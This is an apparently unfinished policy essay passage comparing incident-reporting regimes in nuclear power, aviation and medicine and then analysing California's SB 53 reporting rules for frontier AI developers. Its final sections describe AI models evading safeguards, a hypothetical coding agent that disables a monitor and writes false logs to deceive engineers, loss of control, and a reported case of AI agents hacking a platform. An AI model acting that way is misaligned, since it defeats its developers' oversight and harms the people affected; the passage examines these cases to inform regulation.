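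When a report describes equipment that was broken while the plant ran normally, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the yearly risk of core damage and multiply that increase by how long the fault lasted. If a broken pump raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, and nobody noticed for three months, the added probability is 0.00004 × 0.25, or 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the threshold. The duration is often hard to determine because operators must estimate how long a failed set of safety equipment stayed out of service after they discovered the failure, but the fault may have begun weeks earlier.

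These figures depend on the model, especially on guesses about what a crew would do under pressure, so one in 1,250 is an estimate rather than a measurement. But the method is good for ranking, and an analyst can rerun it when somebody disputes an assumption. It also gives the regulator a consistent way to take near misses seriously.

### Far fewer reports than before

American operators filed more than 2,000 licensee event reports a year in the late 1980s, or about 20 per reactor. Liu and colleagues counted 1,580 from 2016 to 2023, an average of just under 200 a year, or about two per reactor.

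Some of the fall came from changes to the reporting rules. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended both rules to cut reporting of events with little or no safety significance and to extend the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60. But most of the improvement is probably real. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer over the period, and a company can hardly hide one, because the plant stops sending electricity to the grid.

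A plant may file few event reports because little goes wrong there or because its staff don't look very hard for problems. The NRC's inspectors help it tell the difference, which a regulator relying on reports alone could not do.

### Careful wording and slow decline

Anyone who might sue or fine a nuclear operator can read its event reports, so the operator has good reason to write them defensively, and the words "if known" allow this. A report can describe a failed valve in great detail and mention only briefly the management decision to postpone its maintenance.

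The required contents limit this, because a company has to answer specific questions about causes, timing and backup equipment. That may be partly why the public reports in Liu and colleagues' comparison explained causes better than INPO's records did, though fuller explanations are not necessarily more candid.

Slow decline is a harder problem, because both rules depend on events. At Davis-Besse, rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters for years before anyone found the cavity, and staff had kept changing the filters. A clogged filter is not on the NRC's list. One trigger, for a single cause that could disable safety equipment in different systems, has an exception for "normal and expected wear or degradation". The exception is reasonable, since every plant wears out gradually and routine wear doesn't need a report. But it relies on operators to notice when wear is no longer normal,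 and operators who run their plants badly are the least likely to notice.

Lowering the reporting threshold would not help much, because the NRC would receive thousands of reports about filters and have to find the one that mattered. Inspections and analysis of trends across plants are better suited to detecting slow decline, and INPO's larger collection of minor failures is useful for the trend analysis.

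### The fight over the telephone call

The industry complains mainly about the burden of reporting, especially under the telephone rule. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish immediate notification for non-emergency events. Resident inspectors are already on site, and plants could tell them about these events informally.

The NRC's staff warned that dropping some notifications could leave the agency less aware of significant events and make those events less visible to the public. They also questioned whether managing voluntary reports was a good use of inspectors' time. But they accepted that the rule could be more efficient, and the NRC concluded in an analysis published in November 2022 that it could eliminate six of the notifications and improve its guidance on two more.

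In June 2024, the NRC's acting executive director for operations asked the agency's commissioners for permission to publish a proposed rule (Furstenau, 2024, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*). The rule targets reports of events that, according to the NRC's regulatory analysis, are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action from the agency, or are traceable by other means.

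A much larger effort overtook this one on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad package that would update the rules on reporting non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The package is still only a proposal. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November 2026 as the date for the final rule. By September, the date had slipped to 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In October 2026, the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order, a separate one that lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors when they apply for commercial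 licences (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

The order has therefore changed neither reporting rule so far. The one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines and the 60-day written report remain in force. The NRC last amended the rule for the deadlines in March 2023 and the rule for the written report in August 2007. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new licensing route meant to suit many kinds of reactor. Plants that use it will follow a parallel rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

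If the NRC required telephone reports for fewer events, the loss to the public would depend on which calls it dropped. An unexpected reactor shutdown also requires a written report, so dropping that call would only delay the news, by up to 60 days. But three of the current telephone triggers have no direct counterpart in the written-report rule: a contaminated person's transfer to hospital, a major loss of emergency communications, and an event that prompts a press release or a call to another agency. If the NRC dropped those calls, licensees might not have to report some of these events at all.

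The other changes under way make this more important. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a separate proposal from July 2026 that would let operators use risk calculations to justify more plant changes without the NRC's prior approval. If the NRC checks less in advance, it has to learn more from what goes wrong afterwards. A letter of 18 September, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), addresses the whole programme, which covers 47 regulations and 27 separate rulemakings. It questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety and public confidence, and gives the agency 15 days to list and justify the changes.

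## How the two nuclear channels are connected

The NRC also learns from reports that it does not require. INPO lets the agency see much of what operators tell INPO, under an agreement dating from the 1980s. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) sets out the terms in detail. The two organisations revised it in 2010 only because INPO had renamed one of its products (Andersen, 2010, *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*). They adopted a newer version in September 2013, so some of the 2007 clauses may have changed. JANSI (2016), a Japanese industry safety body, has translated the 2013 version.

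Neither side can enforce the agreement. The NRC may depart from it whenever its legal duties require, and it promises only to warn INPO first if practical.

### What each side shares

| What passes between them | How the recipient gets it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| INPO's event notices | INPO sends them, and NRC staff read them on the agency's internal network | The NRC keeps them from the public |
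| News of events that INPO judges significant | Analysts from both sides hold periodic conference calls | Facts only, with no advice on policy |
| Equipment-failure records | The NRC uses INPO's database | A separate contract governs access |
| Plants' performance figures | INPO sends them on request, and radiation doses every quarter | The NRC may publish the doses and broad industry results, but generally not other figures for a named plant |
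| INPO's evaluations of plants | NRC staff read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta | The agreement provides for reading, not for copies |
| Safety issues the NRC is reviewing, and notices it is planning | The NRC describes them in the same calls | Only what the NRC makes public |

INPO gives the NRC more information than it gets back, because the NRC generally can't share anything that it withholds from the public. INPO benefits in other ways, since the NRC tries not to duplicate INPO's work and schedules team inspections so that they don't conflict with INPO's visits.

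The evaluations are the most sensitive item in the table. INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read them. The Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records, generally covers only records an agency holds, so a report that an inspector reads and hands back stays private.

NRC staff may also watch an INPO evaluation if the plant agrees. The observer would not normally come from the NRC region that oversees the plant, presumably so that the visit does not feel like an inspection.

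### Telling INPO is not telling the NRC

An operator that reports an event to INPO must still report it to the NRC. Nothing in the memorandum lets an operator substitute a report to INPO for the telephone call or written report to the NRC, and both parties acknowledge that the NRC's legal responsibilities are "paramount". The NRC also agrees not to cite INPO's training and construction documents as a way to meet its requirements, because citing them could turn a private body's standards into law.

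One partial exception is the operating data that operators used to send the NRC each month, such as the hours a reactor had run, the electricity it had produced and the reason for each shutdown. Many operators now enter these figures in an INPO system, and INPO forwards them to the NRC every quarter, normally within 45 days. This covers only plants whose licence conditions no longer include the monthly report. The NRC dropped the monthly reporting requirement before it accepted INPO's data, and it can use the data without restriction.

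INPO's obligations are less clear when it is the first to learn of a reportable event. If a visiting INPO team finds a wrongly closed valve that blocks both of a plant's emergency pumps, the operator must call the NRC within eight hours. If the operator doesn't, no clause specifically directs INPO to call instead.

Two more general clauses might bring the valve to the NRC's attention. Under the first, INPO tells the NRC about events that INPO's own screening has found significant. Under the second, if either party holds restricted information that it has verified and that matters to an important safety conclusion, it is supposed to take "appropriate and timely steps" to lift the restriction. Both are only best-efforts commitments. The 1988 version, which the NRC kept on file, also called for "a reasonable degree of care" in getting significant safety information to the other side in time,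 but that phrase had been dropped by 2007.

The wording on follow-up also became narrower. Because INPO has its own ways of making members fix problems, the NRC agreed in 1988 to limit its follow-up "primarily" to INPO findings that were potentially significant for safety and that it had no other reasonable way to deal with. The 2007 text drops both "primarily" and "potentially". Both edits leave more of the follow-up to INPO, though practice may not have changed much.

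The memorandum removes one reason for operators to hide things from INPO. If an INPO evaluation leads an operator to discover that it has broken an NRC rule, the NRC treats the violation as leniently as one the operator found on its own.

### From a failed pump to a regulator's number

In 1996 the NRC proposed a rule that would have required operators to report data on the reliability of important safety equipment. The industry offered to supply the data voluntarily through INPO, and the NRC accepted.

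Suppose a cooling pump fails to start during a test. The plant records the failure in INPO's database, which also shows how often such pumps have had to start and how long they have run. According to slides posted by PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that works for the NRC, then check the record against a standard definition of failure, because plants describe failures differently. If pumps of this type have failed 4 times in 2,000 attempts, the failure rate is 0.2 per cent. The NRC uses rates like this in its risk models, including those that estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor core.

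INPO's systems also supply data for the performance indicators that the NRC publishes for each plant and grades by colour from green to red. One of them, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, tracks whether emergency equipment has been working and available. Operators enter the data in INPO's system, which calculates the index, and they then submit the results to the NRC.

The index measures how much extra risk comes from equipment that performs worse than a baseline. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a pump should be out of service 1 per cent of the time, but one plant's pump is out 1.5 per cent of the time. By the plant's risk model, losing the pump permanently would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of core damage. The extra 0.5 per cent of downtime therefore adds 0.005 × 0.0001, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That is below one in a million, so the plant stays green. The real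 index adds up such figures for several components and includes failures to start or run.

INPO does not guarantee the accuracy of its performance data, for which plant operators remain responsible. The NRC has agreed to check the data with a plant before using them in a decision about that plant. The NRC also lets INPO and the industry's trade association comment on documents based on the data before it publishes them. This helps catch errors, but it also gives the industry an early look at any criticism.

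### The fight over INPO's reports

Any document that INPO sends to the NRC becomes a government record that anyone can ask to see. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, asked for a series of INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. INPO had supplied them on the understanding that the NRC would not release them without its consent. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential commercial information.

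The lawsuit lasted eight years. Under a 1974 precedent called *National Parks*, business information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO's reports fitted this test badly because utilities hardly competed and the NRC could have compelled operators to hand over the same sort of information. A trial judge ruled for the NRC in 1986, but an appeal panel sent the case back for better evidence that disclosure would make the reports worse. The judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990. A second appeal panel was also dissatisfied, and two of its three members suggested that the full court should reconsider the test. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts this history and calls the case "exceptionally complicated".

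In August 1992 the full D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the NRC, by seven votes to four, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The court kept the old test for information that a company must give the government. For information that a company gives voluntarily, it created a test that is much easier to meet. The government may withhold such information if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

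The majority reasoned that public disclosure poses a different risk to the government depending on whether a report is compelled or voluntary. The government will still receive a report it compels, but the company may write it less reliably. A company that volunteers reports may stop sending them. The voluntary case fits INPO, which was not obliged to share its reports and relied on candid comments from plant employees to produce them.

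Critical Mass objected that an agency and an industry could now "conspire" to keep information secret by having the industry volunteer what the agency had the power to demand. According to Amy Rees, in *Recent Developments Regarding the Freedom of Information Act* (1995), the court replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That is a fair reading of the Act, but it doesn't resolve the objection. The bargain over reliability data a few years later followed the same pattern, although nobody needed to conspire. The NRC accepted voluntary data in place of a proposed rule, and the database remained closed.

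Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the first appeal panel's opinion and later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. She argued that the new test let companies make information confidential merely by withholding it from the public "long enough to show a custom", without a judge reviewing whether the custom was reasonable. The requesters also had no commercial motive. They wanted to know how well the NRC was overseeing reactors, and the Act exists to allow that kind of public scrutiny.

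Amy Rees thought the dissent overlooked that a document released to a campaign group is also available to competitors, with no limits on how they use it. She also argued that material volunteered by a business reveals little about the government. That argument applies to many businesses, but much less to INPO, because the NRC uses INPO's evaluations to decide which of its own inspections it can skip.

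In 1990, a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One wrote a letter about a reactor in New York, which a senator forwarded to the NRC. The group argued that INPO was evaluating plants in place of the NRC, so the public should be able to read INPO's reports as it could the NRC's. It quoted a memorandum in which INPO defended secrecy by saying that publication might bring "public and/or political pressure" on the NRC to act on INPO's findings. The group was hardly neutral, but it seems right on this narrow point, because protecting what a plant worker told an evaluator is easier to justify than protecting the regulator from pressure to follow up.

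The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, and the distinction between voluntary and compelled information lasted until the Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. Six justices ruled that the figures were confidential and rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. They held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. They saw no good reason to give "confidential" two meanings depending on whether the law had required the information.

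Compelled reports thus lost the stronger presumption of openness they had kept under *Critical Mass*. The justices did not decide whether a government promise of secrecy is required. According to a law firm's page, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, several courts have since held that it isn't. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) expected less public disclosure but noted that some companies might become more willing to share information.

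Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the old test was too strict but wanted proof of some genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that the public would otherwise lose information for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". A 2016 amendment to the Act, which came too late to apply to the newspaper's request, lets agencies withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects.

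The nuclear event reports remained public, since an operator could hardly claim that it customarily keeps them private. But under the ruling, making a new reporting scheme mandatory does not by itself make the reports public. Legislators who want the public to see them have to write that into the law. They can also make the reports confidential by law, as California did for AI companies' reports.

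### Davis-Besse in 2002

The two channels were far from independent at Davis-Besse, so having both added less safety than it could have. If each channel missed one dangerous fault in ten, and they missed them independently, both would miss only one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1).

When workers found the cavity in the reactor's lid in March 2002, boric acid had probably been eating into the steel for several years. Both the NRC and the industry had received several warnings of this danger. In 1988 the NRC had asked operators to show that they had programmes to control boric acid corrosion. In 1991 a nozzle in a reactor lid cracked and leaked at Bugey in France. In 1998 the acid corroded nuts that held a valve together at Davis-Besse itself, and the NRC took enforcement action.

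The NRC's own task force reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It found that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to properly review and follow up on operating experience. It also found that the plant's managers had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had about the plant.

The event-reporting rules had required little from the operator, because the unexplained leakage of cooling water stayed below the licence limit of one gallon a minute and the reactor kept running. The NRC's inspectors could still have caught the problem. They knew about several symptoms, including boric acid on the lid and the clogged filters, but did not recognise what these meant. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) concluded in May 2004 that the NRC should have prevented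 the corrosion. The NRC had rated Davis-Besse a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The accounting office also criticised the decision to let the plant run until February 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut it down sooner, but they had no specific guidance for such a decision, and the office judged that their risk estimate was flawed.

INPO's teams had visited Davis-Besse regularly, but INPO did not get the problem fixed either. In November 2002 it sent its members a high-level notice about the corrosion, which was useful to other plants but came too late for Davis-Besse.

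Both channels relied on what the plant's staff looked for and how they described it. The company had repeatedly put off cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid's condition and past inspections. Better sharing between INPO and the NRC would not have corrected an account that was wrong from the start. That required someone to inspect the lid itself, and in February 2003 the NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect their lids on a fixed schedule.

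### What the arrangement needs from a regulator

Several parts of this arrangement would be hard to copy without an agency like the NRC. The clearest example is the rule that officials may read INPO's evaluations but not keep them. The rule works because a resident inspector can read that INPO found weak maintenance, return the report, and then inspect the maintenance directly. An official in a distant office who had to return the report would have little more than their memory of it.

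Inspectors also give operators a reason to be honest, because an inspector might find a broken pump that an operator has hidden from INPO and the NRC. The lenient treatment of violations that a company finds itself depends on the same risk, since admitting a problem is attractive mainly when someone else might find it first. Inspectors on site can still miss problems, as they did at Davis-Besse.

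The NRC's legal powers matter too. INPO shares information voluntarily, but INPO and its members know that the NRC could demand much of it from operators if the sharing stopped. In 1997 the NRC could accept reliability data through INPO because it had a draft rule to fall back on. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down if pressure from the industry fails, as it did at Peach Bottom, so it can leave INPO to handle most of its own findings.

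The licence ties these powers to a particular plant. It sets the operating limits that trigger many of the reports, and the NRC can amend it when a reporting duty becomes redundant, as it did with the monthly figures. California's SB 53 does not license AI models or place inspectors in developers' offices, so a state official who doubted a developer's report would have no resident inspector to ask.

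## Confidential reporting run by a neutral party: aviation and medicine

Nuclear companies report through two channels, one to a body they own and one to an agency that can fine them. American aviation has a third arrangement, a channel run by the space agency NASA, which neither belongs to the airlines nor regulates them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to describe their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons.

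The history resembles that of Three Mile Island. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport outside Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

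The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up an incident reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report to a regulator, according to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential report on medical errors that used aviation as a model. So NASA began receiving the reports instead, and the FAA still funds the programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

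### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of its monthly bulletin, includes a report from a private pilot who was flying up the Californian coast. The pilot radioed controllers at least four times before reaching the restricted airspace around Monterey and got no answer. The pilot then descended to pass beneath the outer part of that airspace, turned to stay close to land, and strayed half a mile into the inner part for about a minute. The pilot admits losing track of the airspace and choosing to fly under it rather than over it. The pilot also says radio reception south of Carmel has been bad for years, and suggests putting a transceiver on a ridge there.

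A pilot can file such a report online or by post. An identification strip at the top of the form holds the sender's name and contact details. NASA doesn't accept anonymous reports, and its analysts sometimes call the sender to clarify what happened.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the sender as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. The FAA's guidance on the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says there has never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

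Less than 20 per cent of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, but anyone can search the ones that do. When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, compared with about 400 a month when the system began. Almost half came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and 432 came from controllers. NASA issued 35 alerts that month, or about one for every 340 reports. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

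These numbers are a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA does not verify the reports, and a rise can reflect more mistakes, more flights or more willingness to admit mistakes. The system's effect on safety is also hard to measure. NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. But it acknowledges nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

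NASA also has no power to make anyone fix a problem. In the August bulletin, a controller described a near-collision on an approach to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey and wrote, "I am begging, absolutely begging" for someone to review it. Controllers had been complaining about the danger for years. By the time the Institute of Medicine looked at the system, NASA had been warning about problems with aircraft call signs for 23 years. NASA avoided recommending particular solutions because it thought this would compromise its position as an "honest broker". That neutrality may help it get reports, but others have to follow up on them.

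### What the regulator gives up

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. The FAA also promises not to seek reporters' identities. But it can still act on a violation it discovers another way. Air Facts Journal, an aviation magazine, points out that the FAA usually opens an investigation because it has other information about the incident.

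In that case, the report gives the pilot a second protection. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

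This is a limited safe harbour, meaning a legal promise to restrict or rule out the use of a good-faith report against the person who made it. If radar had recorded the Monterey pilot's incursion, the pilot could have used the stamped strip to avoid a licence suspension. If that case had ended in a finding of violation, the pilot could not have used the waiver again for the next five years.

Accidents and crimes get neither protection. NASA leaves the names on these reports and forwards those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation. Under 49 CFR 830, an aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. An accident is broadly an event that kills or seriously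 injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. A report to NASA doesn't replace notifying the NTSB.

Aviation's protection for reporters therefore depends partly on how an event turned out. If the system had existed in 1974, the United crew could have reported their mistake to NASA in confidence. The TWA crew made the same mistake but crashed, so their case went to accident investigators.

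Removing names also means that an airline can't use NASA's records to find problems in its own operations. In 1997 the FAA began testing a different arrangement, the Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee's report identifies the flight and pilot and goes to both the airline and the FAA. A committee of employee, airline and FAA representatives then decides what to correct. Airlines can also send copies of reports from their internal systems to NASA, so both the airline and NASA can use the same report.

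### Two tiers for hospitals

The Institute of Medicine wanted hospitals to have a mandatory and a voluntary reporting channel, run by different bodies. Hospitals would have to report to state governments any deaths and serious injuries caused by medical care, and the states would investigate and publish the results. Hospitals could report near misses and minor injuries to voluntary, confidential systems.

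The Institute of Medicine's committee disagreed about how much reported information to protect from use in lawsuits. Some members wanted to protect all of it, because they thought fear of litigation stopped people from disclosing errors. Others argued that the public had a right to know and that liability was a legitimate way to hold people responsible. The Institute settled on protecting voluntary reports but not mandatory ones, though it wanted states to finish investigating before they released anything. Hospital risk managers still objected. Healthcare Risk Management's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers* describes their fear that plaintiffs' lawyers would use the reports, leading staff to hide errors.

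Congress acted on the voluntary half in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can now contract with a patient safety organisation, a body that analyses errors and suggests improvements. Insurers, regulators and accreditors can't run one. Information that the hospital prepares for this organisation and sends to it becomes "patient safety work product". With limited exceptions, lawyers can't subpoena it or use it as evidence, and the public can't get it under the Freedom of Information Act, as ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021) explains.

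The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows the dose, but normally can't get the hospital's analysis for its patient safety organisation. That analysis might include causes such as similar labels on two drugs and a shortage of staff on the ward.

Congress let many patient safety organisations receive reports instead of creating a single receiver like NASA. There were 108 of these organisations in 2023, and the government can't make them send data to the national database that the Act created. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that only 3 of 44 organisations working with hospitals had sent any data in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organisation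 told the inspectors that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

Part of the problem is that the organisations define harm differently, so their data are incompatible. But many hospitals also don't trust the privilege. State courts have interpreted it inconsistently, and some hospitals fear that the health department will punish them for what they report. Medicine arguably has stronger legal protection than aviation, because the privilege also applies in private lawsuits. But that protection has inspired less confidence, perhaps because NASA's promise is simpler and NASA has kept it for decades.

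The privilege may also help hospitals keep information from families. Patient advocates told the inspectors that some hospitals might be reporting events to these organisations mainly for that purpose, but the inspectors did not establish whether this happens. An earlier survey, HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80 per cent said its analysis had helped prevent further harm, although this is the hospitals' own opinion.

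### How much hospitals miss

A hospital can't report an event to a patient safety organisation if its staff never recorded it. Federal inspectors have twice measured how often hospitals miss harm to patients. They reviewed the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients, identified the harm themselves, and checked whether the hospitals had captured it.

The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, came out in January 2012 and covered patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured an estimated 14 per cent of harm events. For 61 per cent of all events, staff had not thought there was anything to report. The remaining 25 per cent were events that staff usually reported but had not reported in these cases. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious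 events, those that caused death or permanent disability.

In July 2025, the inspectors published a second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. It covered 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had failed to capture 49 per cent of those. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured the other 94 events, or 35 per cent. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

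The fall from 86 per cent missed to 49 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first figure covers incident reporting systems alone and the second also counts other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals flagged many of the 94 events through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients. Some of the improvement is probably real, but staff may not have become much better at reporting.

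Captured events often led to no investigation or improvement. The inspectors had enough information about 48 of them to see what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 and made improvements after 11.

The mandatory channel also did badly. In October 2018, only 26 states and the District of Columbia had mandatory systems for reporting patient harm, although the Institute of Medicine had proposed a national one. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) found that state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15. Hospitals were required to report eight events to states and had reported one. Two of the seven they did not report to states had contributed to patients' deaths.

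Fifteen events is a small number, and the inspectors counted "don't know" as "not reported". Still, the hospitals already knew about these events. Maxwell suggests confusion over the rules was a likely cause of the missed reports. One hospital, for example, did not report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

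### Would it work for AI companies?

NASA's system is an attractive model for AI, but it relies on pilots gaining something from a report. Controllers and radar can detect many of their mistakes. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a pilot expects a 30 per cent chance that the FAA will discover a mistake and suspend their licence for 60 days. Filing a report removes an expected loss of 18 days (0.3 × 60). If the chance of discovery were 1 per cent, filing would save only 0.6 days, and the pilot might reasonably decide not to report.

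An AI company is often closer to the second case. If one of its models gets around a safeguard on the company's own computers, the main evidence is in the company's logs, and no outsider may ever find out. A promise of immunity is then worth little to the company, which is a problem for the safe harbours some people have proposed for AI. The promise is worth more when a model affects somebody else's systems, since the victim may notice and complain.

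Hospitals are a better comparison in this respect because, like AI companies, they hold most of the evidence about their own failures. The inspectors could count the missing reports only because they could read the patients' records. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI company without access to its logs.

An engineer at an AI company is more like a pilot. The engineer may know about a failure that managers would prefer to keep quiet, and could describe it to a neutral receiver without the company's agreement. But the FAA's waiver protects pilots who report to NASA from FAA penalties, whereas an engineer would mainly fear being fired or sued by their employer. Removing the engineer's name might not help much if only five people had seen the logs. Engineers who report would therefore need legal protection against retaliation by their employers, which the FAA's waiver does not provide.

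## California's SB 53 and other American reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, protects some AI engineers against retaliation and requires their employers to report certain incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Most of the act concerns documents that AI developers must publish, such as a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The incident rules fill about two pages. Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes.

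### Four kinds of incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the act defines four kinds. Short summaries of the law tend to leave out the conditions attached to each kind, but those conditions exclude much of what might go wrong. (A model's "weights" are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds.)

| What happens | Must somebody be hurt? | Other conditions |
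|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Not necessarily, since property damage can be enough | A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident |
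| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | None, and the act does not define "loss of control" |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No | It must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

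These conditions produce some odd results. If a developer loses control of a model operating a robot arm and the arm breaks a technician's wrist, the developer must report it, because any bodily injury is enough. But if an AI agent breaks into a hospital chain's computers on its own and does $200 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer need not report it, on the natural reading of the act, unless the agent also deceived the developer. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold.

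The rule on stolen weights is more worrying because a developer has to tell California about a theft only if it results in death or injury, and by then a warning may be of little use. A thief with enough computers can run a frontier model from its stolen weights without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back.

Only the fourth kind of incident clearly covers near misses. For example, a coding agent inside an AI company might switch off a monitoring program and write false log entries so that engineers think the program is still running. The company would have to decide whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the act does not explain. If the agent had switched off the monitor openly, there would be no deception and probably nothing to report. Deceiving a customer or another company does not count either.

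The exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. A company can run such tests without reporting each time its model deceives it. The exemption would not apply if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of its programming ability.

Nuclear operators must report many safety faults that harmed nobody, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule for an AI safeguard that turns out to have been broken for months. When OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the state said even that incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

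### Who must report, and how quickly

The duty to report incidents applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face a penalty for failing to report.

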